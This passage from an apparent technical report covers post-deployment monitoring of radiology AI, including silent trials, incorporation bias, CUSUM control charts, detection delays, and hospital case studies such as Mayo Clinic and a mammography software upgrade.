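The Royal College of Radiologists sets out a protocol for comparing the radiologist's report with the output of an AI that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A department makes the comparison first in shadow mode, in which the AI analyses every X-ray but clinicians cannot see the results, and again after the AI goes live.

In the simple version, staff collect all the X-rays that the AI flagged over a set period and check each flag against the image and the report. They also look at the emergency department's notes to see whether the doctors there recognised the pneumothorax before the report arrived. Checking the flags gives the positive predictive value but, as in Rohren's study, not the number of misses.

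The fuller version uses a keyword search or a language model to find every report that mentions a pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax". An expert reviews the disagreements where possible. Staff then count each X-ray as follows:

| | Report describes a pneumothorax | Report does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a pneumothorax | True positive | False positive |
| AI does not flag one | False negative | True negative |

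Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values follow from these four counts. A pneumothorax that the AI found and the radiologist missed would count as a false positive under a literal reading of the rules. The expert's review has to correct such cases, and the Royal College measures them separately with the enhanced detection rate, which is the number of confirmed cases that only the AI found divided by all confirmed cases.

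In the German study *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021), Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues ran Aidoc's detector on 4,946 head CTs from 18 hospitals. The hospitals had not yet started using the detector, so the radiologists' reports were independent of it. The radiologist and the AI both found a bleed in 205 scans. A neuroradiologist reviewed the 162 disagreements and confirmed 33 more bleeds that only the radiologist had reported and 29 that only the AI had flagged. The enhanced detection rate was therefore 29 of 267 bleeds, or 10.9%.

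Nobody reviewed the 4,579 scans on which the report and the AI agreed there was no bleed. Kundisch and colleagues therefore describe their miss rates as estimates and say that their design could not measure diagnostic accuracy.

### Misses that disappear from the count

If the AI and the radiologist both miss a bleed, they agree, so the audit records a true negative and no expert reviews the scan.

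When the radiologists have not seen the AI's results, a hospital can roughly estimate how many findings both missed. In the German data, the AI missed 33 of the 238 bleeds in the reports, or 14%. If it also missed 14% of the bleeds that the radiologists overlooked, the 29 it caught would be 86% of about 34, which leaves about five that both missed. The true number is probably higher, because faint bleeds are hard for both to detect.

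Agreement with the radiologist's report is no longer a reliable estimate of the AI's accuracy once radiologists can see the AI's answer. If a negative result makes them search less carefully, they can miss the same findings the AI missed, and those errors count as agreement. This incorporation bias can make measured agreement rise while care gets worse.

Take 100 patients with bleeds, of which the AI misses ten. In the first period, radiologists miss five, including four that the AI also missed. In the second, they have come to rely on the AI more and miss nine, eight of them shared:

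| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds present | 100 | 100 |
| AI misses | 10 | 10 |
| Radiologists miss | 5 | 9 |
| Both miss | 4 | 8 |
| Bleeds in the reports | 95 | 91 |
| Bleeds in the reports that the AI flagged | 89 | 89 |
| Measured sensitivity | 89/95 = 93.7% | 89/91 = 97.8% |

The AI's true sensitivity is 90% in both periods, but its measured sensitivity rises by four percentage points because the reports miss four more bleeds in the second period. Those four patients go home without a diagnosis. Expert review of the disagreements would hardly help, because it would add back only the one bleed in each period that the AI alone found. Measured sensitivity would then be 90 of 96 (93.8%) in the first period and 90 of 92 (97.8%) in the second.

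The same effect can hide a real decline. If the AI's misses rose from 10 to 15 and the radiologists' rose from 5 to 10, with 9 bleeds missed by both, the reports would contain 90 bleeds and the AI would have flagged 84 of them. Measured sensitivity would be 93.3%, almost the same as in the first period, although true sensitivity had dropped to 85%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast shared misses accumulate in ordinary practice. In the mammography experiment, experienced readers caught far fewer cancers after the AI had missed them, which suggests that the mechanism is real. But in the Moscow hospitals, radiologists reported all 45 bleeds that the AI missed. The effect may also be small for products that radiologists mostly ignore. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge incorporation bias in their lung nodule study, but argue that radiologists who disagreed with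 the AI so often were probably not relying on it much.

False alarms can also go uncounted when a radiologist accepts them. Rohren's reviewers found one such case among their 200. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed a fall in rejected embolism flags, which would appear on a monitor as a rise in positive predictive value from 70% to 88%, whether or not the AI had improved. Luis and colleagues saw agreement rise at one NHS trust, and that rise is just as hard to interpret.

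### Hiding the AI's results

The most direct remedy is to hide the AI's results from radiologists for a trial period so that their reports stay independent. The Royal College calls this shadow mode, and it is also known as a silent trial. It can expose serious faults before they affect patients. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. They traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

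A silent trial delays whatever help the AI would have given patients. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent trials of models that predict deterioration in hospital patients lasted 4.4 months on average, ranging from two weeks to ten months. Imaging trials may differ, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists on how to run them. In the German study, the detector found 29 bleeds in five months that the reports had missed, or about six a month across the 18 hospitals. At least 20 of them were less than 5 mm across, so the harm from waiting may have been modest, but 25 occurred outside regular working hours, when a second look is hardest to get.

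A silent trial keeps radiologists' reports independent of the AI only until the AI goes live. A hospital could test each new version silently beside the old one, but its radiologists would still see the old version's results, which would influence their reports. Hiding the AI's results for a random share of scans indefinitely would preserve a clean comparison, but the AI could not help those patients.

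### Reading a random sample again

Misses shared by the AI and the radiologist's report are found only if somebody rereads scans on which the two agree. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the work this takes. Thirty radiologists at a British teleradiology company reread 1,315 head CTs, drawn at random from 27,432 that the AI had analysed over four months. They found 112 bleeds, of which the AI had flagged 96 (85.7%).

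The audit took about 110 hours, assuming five minutes a scan, and cost about $11,000 at $100 an hour. The company learned that the AI's true rate of agreement on bleeds was probably between 77.8% and 91.6%. With a range that wide, the company could easily miss a fall from 86% to 80%, and it would need about four times as many scans to halve the width.

The auditors looked at the images first, but saw the original report and the AI's result before they recorded a verdict. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the auditors. (Four of the seven researchers work for the company that makes the AI.) Blinding would have taken little effort, since the software only had to hide both until the auditor had entered a verdict.

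A department mainly worried about shared misses could reread only the scans that both the AI and the report called normal. If the 100 bleeds in the example came from 1,300 scans, about 1,200 scans would be in this group. About one in 300 of these would contain a missed bleed in the first period, and one in 150 in the second. Rereading 600 scans from each period would find about two missed bleeds in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 scans from each period, the expected numbers would be 10 and 20, a difference less likely to be due to chance, but the rereading would take 250 hours per period.

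If radiologists stop reporting some scans altogether, rereading becomes unavoidable. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that a hospital can no longer audit disagreements between AI and radiologists if it lets AI issue normal reports by itself, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of those X-rays.

### Waiting for pathology and outcomes

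The Royal College considers pathology results or the patient's final outcome the ideal reference standard, but follow-up is often missing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had another scan for pulmonary embolism within 30 days. Those who did were probably sicker than the rest or had more doubtful first results.

Even a second scan may not settle who was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the AI had found none, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The same problem arose in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (2022), an audit of 2,916 head CTs at a trauma centre. The AI had flagged bleeds in four patients whose reports had missed them. Two of these patients had later scans, which no longer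 showed any blood, and the other two had no later scans.

Pathology is more conclusive for cancer, but patients normally have a biopsy only after someone suspects it. A tumour that both the AI and the radiologist missed may not be found until it causes symptoms or appears at the next screening round, a year or more later. By then, the hospital may have replaced the version of the software that missed it.

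## How long a trend monitor takes to raise an alarm

The time a trend monitor takes to detect a fault (the detection delay) depends on how far the fault moves the figure staff follow, how quickly relevant cases arrive and how many false alarms the hospital will tolerate. A fault that one monitor detects in two weeks can take another seven months.

### Control limits

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) divides the variation in a monitored figure into two kinds. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable system, and special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change. Staff should assume variation is common-cause until the figure crosses a control limit, and then look for a special cause.

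The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, usually has limits three standard deviations above and below the normal average. A stable figure that follows a bell curve stays within them 99.73% of the time, so a chart with one point a day gives a false alarm about once a year. With limits at two standard deviations, staff would notice real changes sooner but get a false alarm about every three weeks.

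A trend monitor can also miss a real change. Suppose a hospital does 100 head scans a day and its bleed detector normally flags 9.25% of them, or about 65 a week. Alarm limits set three standard deviations from that average would be about 42 and 88. If a fault removed three or four flags a week, almost every weekly count would still fall inside the limits, and an alarm could take years.

Statisticians measure how quickly a monitor raises an alarm by its average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* distinguishes the run length of a stable process, which should be long, from that of a changed one, which should be short. Widening the chart's limits lengthens both, so false alarms become rarer but real changes take longer to detect.

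### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart judges each point alone and ignores a run of slightly bad weeks. A CUSUM chart adds the evidence up. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, designed a version for deaths after heart surgery that also suits AI errors. It updates a running score S after every case:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

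W_t = y log R − log(1 − p + Rp)

Here y is 1 if the event happened (say, the AI missed a bleed) and 0 if it did not, p is the expected probability of the event, and R is the odds ratio that the chart is designed to detect. The score starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a control limit, h.

With p = 0.10 and R = 2, the chart looks for a doubling of the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which means a rise in the event rate from 10% to about 18%. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 1.1 is 0.095. Each event therefore adds 0.598 to the score, and each case without one subtracts 0.095:

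| Case | Did the AI miss the bleed? | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.095 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| 3 | No | −0.095 | 0.503 |
| 4 | No | −0.095 | 0.407 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.598 | 1.005 |
| 6 | Yes | +0.598 | 1.603 |

While the true miss rate is 10%, the steps average −0.026 and the score keeps falling back to zero. At 18%, they average +0.031 and the score climbs. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, use a limit of 3.4 for these settings, which gives roughly 1,300 cases between false alarms. Starting from zero, the score would cross that limit after six misses in a row, but not after five.

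Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push the score so far down that a later fault would take longer to trigger an alarm. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons who normally lost 10% of their patients and then lost six in a row. At the end of that run, all of the CUSUM charts were above their limit, compared with 32% of the charts for a popular alternative with no floor.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Steiner and colleagues calculated that a limit of 4.5 would produce a false alarm every 9,600 operations on average, or about every nine years at the surgical centre they studied. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take an average of 215 operations, or two and a half months, to raise an alarm. A chart that simply added up observed minus expected deaths would take 485 operations with the same false-alarm rate.

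R should match the fault that the hospital wants to detect. Luis and colleagues set their charts of chest X-ray outputs to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. For the bleed detector above, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% at 5% prevalence would multiply the odds of a flag by only 0.94. On a chart designed to detect a halving, the score would still tend to drift back to zero, so an alarm would occur mostly by chance.

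Setting R closer to the expected change helps, but only modestly when the change is small. In another of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients. After another 100 patients, 12% of the charts designed to detect a doubling of the odds were above their limit. If the charts had been designed for the smaller change, 15% would have signalled.

For continuous measurements, such as image features, the chart instead adds up distances from the usual average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings, under which the chart ignores the first half a standard deviation of each distance and raises an alarm when the total passes four standard deviations.

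### One fault seen through two signals

Suppose the bleed detector at the hospital with 100 head CTs a day has a specificity of 95%, and its sensitivity falls overnight from 90% to 80%. At 5% prevalence, five patients a day have a bleed. Staff could track the AI's misses among confirmed bleeds, which requires correct labels, or the share of all scans it flags, which doesn't.

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to detect a change from a known rate p₀ to a new rate p₁:

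n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

| | Misses among confirmed bleeds | Share of all scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 10% | 9.25% |
| After the fault | 20% | 8.75% |
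| Cases needed | 69 bleeds | about 20,400 scans |
| Time needed | 14 days | 204 days |
| Extra bleeds missed by then | 7 | 102 |

Both signals respond to the same patients, but the share of scans flagged also includes many false alarms, which make the change harder to see. In 204 days the detector would normally flag about 1,887 scans, and chance alone moves that total by about 41 in either direction. The fault removes 102 flags over that period, so it stands out from chance only after about seven months. By contrast, among 69 bleeds, the fault doubles the expected number of misses from seven to 14.

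Labels help much less if staff combine every kind of error into one rate. Suppose the hospital had a perfect label for every scan but followed only the overall disagreement rate. That rate would rise from 5.25% to 5.75%, and detecting the rise would take about 12,700 scans, or 127 days. Counting missed bleeds separately would shorten the wait to two weeks.

These fixed-sample approximations assume that counting starts on the day of the fault, that staff test the data once at the end, and that they know the old rate exactly. If staff also have to estimate the old sensitivity from a limited sample, the hospital needs about 157 bleeds from before the change and 157 from after it, instead of 69 from after it alone.

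A CUSUM chart suits continuous use better because nobody has to guess when the fault began. With the settings above and a limit of 3.4, a chart of missed bleeds would raise an alarm after roughly 70 bleeds on average, again about two weeks. False alarms would come about every 260 days. Raising the limit by 0.7 would roughly double the time between false alarms and add only about three days to the detection delay. That seems worthwhile for a department with little time to investigate alarms.

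Late labels add directly to the wait. If expert review takes another two weeks, the alarm comes after 28 days, and the bleed detector has missed about 14 extra bleeds instead of seven. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor that sounded an alarm when a mental-health model's precision (positive predictive value) fell by more than 5%. The monitor fired soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but never fired when they were a month late. However, the month's delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so the monitor had almost no time to respond.

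Large changes are much easier to detect. Detecting the rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% in the Royal College of Radiologists' audit example takes only about 104 cases, though the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when it is this small. A department that acted on seven or more disagreements among 104 scans would have a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 73% chance of detecting the rise. A rise from 3% to 4% would take nearly 2,000 scans to detect, because halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

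### Why false alarms multiply

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A hospital that runs a separate test each month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Retesting a running total every day also raises this chance, though more slowly, because successive totals share most of their data. If staff kept retesting indefinitely with the same threshold, they would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

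One solution is to set the limit for the whole monitoring period. Luis and colleagues did this by simulating 5,000 runs of a stable product for each finding. If a hospital keeps monitoring for longer than the simulated period, the chance of a false alarm rises above the intended rate.

Anytime-valid methods keep their guarantee on false alarms no matter how long monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks the results. For example, if the CUSUM score has no floor at zero, the expected probabilities are right and nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 3.0 (the logarithm of 20) is at most 5%. However, without the floor, the total keeps falling while performance is normal, which delays a later alarm. After 500 bleeds with normal performance, the total would be about −13, and the fall in sensitivity would then take about 370 bleeds to push it over the limit, compared with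 about 70 for the ordinary chart.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies anytime-valid monitoring to credit-risk models, using methods that restart the count to handle later changes. It takes the number of defaults in each month as given, so a general rise in defaults does not by itself count as a failure of the model. Imaging monitors should do the same, since a month with more bleeds should not count against the detector.

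Following many findings at once makes false alarms even more likely. With 20 independent charts that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the charts, leaving 0.25% for each. This doubles the wait for each finding, so detecting the fall in sensitivity would take 139 bleeds instead of 69. To reduce this delay, Dolin and colleagues suggest limiting the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate) rather than the chance of any false alarm.

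Changes in the mix of patients cause false alarms that stricter limits cannot prevent, because the monitored figure has in fact changed. In the surgical data, only 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, because the trainees operated on easier cases. Steiner and colleagues found that a chart without risk adjustment wrongly showed the trainees performing better than their peers and one experienced surgeon performing worse. Both signals disappeared once the chart adjusted for each patient's expected risk.

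A hospital can do the same with AI by giving each scan its own value of p. The Geneva detector missed 19% of bleeds when doctors had requested the scan for a suspected bleed, but 6% when they suspected a blocked vessel. With R = 2, a miss in the first group would add 0.52 to the score and a miss in the second would add 0.63, because misses are rarer in the second group. A change in the mix of requests alone would then not trigger an alarm.

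The adjustment can correct only for the factors it includes. Luis and colleagues adjusted for age and sex alone and acknowledge that this may not account for all changes in case mix. Adjusting for too much can also hide faults. If a hospital recalculates the expected miss rate after a scanner upgrade and includes the scanner in the model, the chart will count misses caused by the upgrade as normal.

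Alarm limits that work for one set of patients may also fail for another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM charts to track differences in error rates between patient groups in synthetic data for 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the simulated set of patients than on the disease. The paper concludes that a limit tuned on one set does not transfer to another. Real hospitals may differ in other ways, but this is a good reason to test limits on local data before relying on them.

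### Monitoring with guaranteed error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional, informal checks with hypothesis tests that have error rates set in advance. They cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They propose that a hospital first test whether the data have changed. If the data have changed, the hospital tests whether a performance measure, such as sensitivity, has fallen by more than a tolerable margin. The hospital can also test whether current performance is below a fixed minimum, regardless of past performance.

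Many measures of change have no built-in threshold for an alarm. Dolin and colleagues describe using a permutation test to set one. Software pools the old and new cases, randomly reassigns them to the two periods about 1,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the hospital treats the change as genuine.

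The margin is the most useful part of the proposal because it requires a hospital to decide, before seeing the data, how much decline it will accept. It also delays the alarm. Suppose the bleed detector's known sensitivity was 90%, it is now 80%, and the hospital tolerates a fall of up to five percentage points. The hospital would need about 342 bleeds, or 68 days, to show that sensitivity has fallen by more than the margin, compared with 69 bleeds, or 14 days, without a margin. In those 68 days, the detector would miss 34 more bleeds than it would have at 90% sensitivity.

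The guarantees also depend on assumptions that often fail in hospitals. One is that cases within each period are independent. A patient with a bleed may have several follow-up scans, and a detector that misses the bleed once is likely to miss it again. If every such patient had three scans and the correlation between errors on them was 0.5, the scans would provide only half as much information as the same number of independent scans. A nominal 5% chance of a false alarm would become about 12%. Counting only each patient's first scan would mostly solve this problem.

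Running the tests in sequence can also hide failures, because the hospital learns of a fall in performance only if both tests detect the fault. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

Getting labels is the biggest difficulty. At 5% prevalence, an expert would have to read about 1,380 randomly sampled scans to find 69 bleeds, which would take 115 hours at five minutes per scan. Checking 69 bleeds already described in radiology reports would take about six hours, but it would leave out every bleed that the radiologist had missed.

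Dolin and colleagues suggest asking experts to label the most informative scans first, or training a model to estimate the missing labels. They cite research in which carefully selecting cases kept the tests valid and made them more powerful. But they wrote a position paper with no hospital trial, and they list the shortage of labels and the detection of gradual decline among the open problems. The guaranteed error rates they promise with few labels are therefore still partly a research goal.

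*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that needs no labels and is designed to raise an alarm for harmful changes but not for harmless ones. Its guarantees of a low false-alarm rate and reliable detection hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Like other methods without labels, it cannot detect pure concept shift.

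Dolin and colleagues class control charts as heuristics that lack formal guarantees, which is unfair to the better charts. Steiner and colleagues could calculate how often their chart would give a false alarm and how long it would take to detect a doubling of the odds. They also cite a proof that CUSUM weights of this kind detect the change they target with the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms. These results hold only if the expected probabilities are right, but formal tests also depend on assumptions. A risk-adjusted CUSUM seems more practical for a hospital that has labels for most of its bleeds, and the tolerable margin can guide the choice of R.

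### Small hospitals, rare diseases and pooling

A smaller hospital needs just as many cases to detect the same fault, so it waits longer. The next table applies the earlier formula to other sites with the same fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%:

| Site | Confirmed cases per day | Wait using missed cases | Wait using share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scans a day, 5% prevalence | 5 | 14 days | 204 days |
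| 10 scans a day, 5% prevalence | 0.5 | 138 days | about 5.6 years |
| 100 scans a day, 0.5% prevalence | 0.5 | 138 days | about 35 years |

A rare disease affects the first signal in the same way as a small hospital, because both reduce the number of confirmed cases. The share of scans flagged becomes a less useful signal much faster as the disease gets rarer, because the fault then removes only one flag in every 2,000 scans. A hospital would probably replace the software several times before a monitor tracking that share raised a justified alarm.

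The CUSUM limit should reflect these differences. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* points out that a fair comparison of hospitals has to allow for how many patients each treats in the same period. A chart set to give one false alarm per 1,300 bleeds will give one about every 260 days at the larger hospital, but only every seven years at the smaller one. If the smaller hospital also accepted a false alarm every 260 days, it could lower its limit and detect the fault in roughly two months instead of four and a half.

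Pooling data across hospitals can shorten the wait much more. Ten small hospitals that each scan 10 heads a day together have as many bleeds as the large one. If a software update lowered sensitivity at all ten, monitoring their pooled data would detect the drop in about 14 days, after seven extra missed bleeds in total. If each hospital monitored alone, detection would take 138 days, with seven extra missed bleeds at each hospital, or 70 in total. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends sharing audit findings across NHS networks to spot trends early, and says departments can use its AI registry to find others with the same product.

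Pooling slows detection when the fault is local. If a new scanner lowered sensitivity to 80% at only one of the ten hospitals, pooled sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89%. Detecting that drop would take about 5,700 bleeds, or just over three years, compared with 138 days using the affected hospital's data alone. A network therefore needs a chart for each hospital as well as a pooled one, with limits that allow for false alarms from all 11 charts.

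## What monitoring has caught in hospitals

Published reports on monitoring imaging AI in hospitals describe only a few real faults. Most were broken connections or changed settings, and none was a gradual loss of accuracy caught by a chart. The Mayo Clinic's record is the most useful because it explains what went wrong, how staff noticed and what they did about it. Several other reports show only that a monitoring system can run.

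### The Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

The Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses 17 algorithms it developed itself. Most outline organs or process images rather than flag disease. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one tool, which measures body composition on CT, accounts for nearly four-fifths of those runs.

Cook and colleagues began monitoring the algorithms in earnest in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, which delayed their reports. The team now monitors on three timescales:

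- Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and anyone who reviews an output can file a ticket about an error.
- Every week, the team looks at run counts, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics on dashboards and control charts.
- Every year, it reviews each algorithm in depth, asks users for feedback and compares the scans that failed with those that succeeded.

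The team describes four problems in detail:

| What went wrong | First signal | Who noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scans stopped reaching a tool that maps nerve fibres in the brain | Weekly run count fell to zero | The AI team, from a weekly email and a control chart | Ran the tool on request, then corrected the routing rules |
| Scans stopped reaching a tool that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy | Weekly run count fell to zero | The AI team, from the same email and its own chart | Retired the tool, because a similar model was already in use |
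| A new user responded to the wrong tool's results | Weekly count of user responses rose far above normal | The AI team, while reviewing the previous week | Explained the mistake to the user and improved the training material |
| A tool that outlines arteries in the neck and brain kept crashing | Tickets about individual scans | Imaging specialists who correct the outlines | Stopped sending it very large or finely sliced scans, and developed a new model |

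Counts and charts revealed the first three problems, and staff reports revealed the fourth. Cook and colleagues do not say how long each fault went undetected. With a weekly email, a complete break should show up as an empty week less than two weeks after it starts.

Each of the two tools normally ran about 30 times a week, so an empty week was strong evidence of a fault. Three of Mayo's other algorithms average only three or four runs a week. If a tool averages three and the scans arrive at random, about one week in 20 will be empty with nothing wrong. For strong evidence of a fault, staff would need two empty weeks in a row, which would happen by chance only about once in 400 pairs of weeks.

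The retired prostate tool is a weaker example of successful monitoring than the nerve-fibre tool. The alarm was correct, but it mainly helped free up computing equipment and remove a source of confusion between two similar models. There is no sign that any patient went without an outline.

The misdirected responses are a better argument for following trends. The new user wanted results from a kidney stone tool but also responded to body composition results shown in the same viewer. This mattered because a response can allow a result into the patient's record. Only the weekly total was unusual; each response would have looked normal on its own, and the AI's outputs may all have been correct.

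### A fault that took until the annual review to explain

The artery tool's crashes were obvious to the imaging specialists, who then had to draw the outline from scratch. The median time to a finished outline was 19 minutes when the tool worked and 44 minutes when it crashed.

Specialists filed tickets when the tool crashed, but each case looked different and nobody could see a pattern. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. The tool runs about 159 times a week, so a 5% failure rate would mean about eight crashes a week. If several specialists shared the work, each might see only one or two of them.

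The team found the cause at the 2024 annual review, when it compared failures across scanner types. Many of the crashes involved new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce much finer images. But some scans from these machines did not cause crashes, so the team looked further and traced the problem to large images and thin slices. It changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

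This helped even though the tool now handled fewer scans. It had often run for more than an hour on the large images before crashing, and a specialist could do the whole job by hand in less time.

Staff noticed the individual failures quickly but took months to explain them. A monthly breakdown of crashes by scanner type would probably have helped them find the cause much sooner. Mayo's monitoring now raises an alert when a new scanner model appears, but Cook and colleagues do not say whether that check was running when the photon-counting scanners arrived.

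These four cases provide little evidence about whether charts can detect falling diagnostic accuracy, because staff can confirm a crash or an empty week without knowing the correct answer. To find outputs that look complete but are wrong, Mayo still relies mainly on people filing tickets, and for three tools it also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected. A hospital that built its own algorithms can also inspect and replace them, whereas one that bought a closed product has to wait for the vendor.

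### The mammography upgrade

The best-known example of an imaging upgrade disrupting AI is the mammography case mentioned earlier. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the clinical team noticed that the AI's recall rate had tripled to nearly half of all exams. The paper the College cites supports the tripling, but the rest of the College's summary is misleading.

Researchers ran the AI on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened in Scotland between 2016 and 2019, so its results did not affect anyone's care. The Royal College's consultation draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, correctly describes this as a retrospective evaluation, but the final guidance says the site had "implemented" the tool.

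The figure of nearly half also has a different cause. With the manufacturer's standard threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, and about 82% of the mammograms dated from before the upgrade. The standard threshold simply did not suit this model of mammography machine, on which nobody had previously evaluated the AI. Only after the manufacturer had set a stricter threshold for the site did the researchers see the effect of the upgrade:

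| | Old mammography software | New mammography software |
|---|---|---|
| AI's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Monitoring showed a sudden jump in the share of women the AI flagged. The researchers traced it to a change in the machines' software version, which is recorded in the image headers. Four machines were upgraded at different times, and the AI's recall rate jumped on each one after its upgrade. The human reader's recall rate stayed roughly the same, so a sudden change in the patients is an unlikely explanation.

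The study gives no figure for detection delay because the researchers found the change years after it happened. A live monitor could have detected it after about 23 women, the number that the sample-size formula for a single test gives for a rise in the recall rate from 11% to 30%. A machine that screens 300 women a month would reach that number in roughly two days.

Repairing the fault would have taken much longer. The manufacturer set separate thresholds for the old and new software, but the data included so few cancers from after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more positive cases. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, a service would have to screen about 4,400 women to find that many. The score-matching method that Roschewitz and colleagues tested might serve in the meantime, since it needs only about 250 examinations and no confirmed cancers.

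The new thresholds also made the AI miss more cancers. In the data that the manufacturer had not used for calibration, the AI caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, down from 298, while the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. The Royal College's summary describes the new recall rate as in line with clinical expectations, although it was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. The summary also describes the AI as highly sensitive to interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds. The AI would have flagged 47 of 138, or 34%, which is not high but may still be useful, because the original readers had missed them all.

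The closest equivalent in live screening comes from London, where Kelly and colleagues caught an excess of recalls by Google's mammography AI after about two weeks, before the AI could affect anyone's care.

### Two versions of a lung nodule tool

The Royal College's second example is an update to the AI itself, a lung nodule tool. Soon after the update, someone noticed that the tool's counts and measurements differed from the old version's. The department then audited scans that both versions had analysed and found the disagreements over counts and follow-up described earlier.

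The audit ran the same scans through both versions of the software, unlike a trend alarm or a check on one patient's result. This removes differences between patients and scanners, so a fairly small sample can expose a change in the software, but it cannot show which version was right. The guidance does not give the number of scans, the time between the update and the audit, or what the department did about patients whose follow-up might have changed.

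Neither the Royal College nor its consultation draft cites a study for the incident, so it appears to come from an unpublished local audit. Wider research makes the incident plausible. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, a systematic review, found that all but one of the studies comparing software packages or measurement methods reported statistically significant differences in nodule volume. Measurements differed even between versions of the same product.

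A software update can make an unchanged nodule appear to have grown. Suppose the old version measured a nodule at 200 mm³ and the new one measures it at 260 mm³. The report would show 30% growth, and the patient might have an unnecessary scan or biopsy. An error in the other direction could hide a growing cancer.

According to the review, several international societies recommend keeping the same software, version and measurement method throughout a patient's follow-up. A hospital can't keep an old version forever, but it could remeasure the earlier scan with the new version. This would correct the problem for each patient, including when an average might not show it because increases in some nodules cancel out decreases in others.

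### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

FAMOS, a monitoring service from Newton's Tree, processes data inside each hospital and shares only summary figures. Luis and colleagues tested it with two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another. X-rays took an average of 20 seconds to appear on the dashboard. The study shows that one platform can monitor two vendors' products at two trusts, but not that the alarms were useful.

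The first monitor checked for unusual images. The researchers reduced each X-ray's feature vector to 27 components, measured how far each one lay from the average, and flagged 78 of the 898 images (8.7%).

That percentage largely reflects how they set the cut-off. They repeatedly resampled the images, noted the distance that separated the most unusual tenth from the rest each time, and chose a cut-off near the top of those distances. A collection made up entirely of good X-rays would also have produced dozens of flags.

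Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had quality problems. Their breakdown covers 66 of the 78 flagged images, or 85%, and they do not explain the difference. Of the 66, 43 had poor positioning, which a radiographer can correct, and 16 showed implants or medical devices, which a radiographer cannot. Another category, artefacts, included 12 images, and some images were in more than one category.

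The paper does not report how many of the other 820 images had the same problems, so it is unclear whether the flagged images were any worse. The sampling plan gives some reason to doubt that they were, since it called for at least 383 X-rays with visible artefacts. If the trust met that target, the monitor missed nearly all of those images.

The second monitor used CUSUM charts to follow how often each product reported each finding. It gave four signals:

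- The first product reported widespread upper-lung opacity more often than expected.
- It reported calcification of the aortic arch less often.
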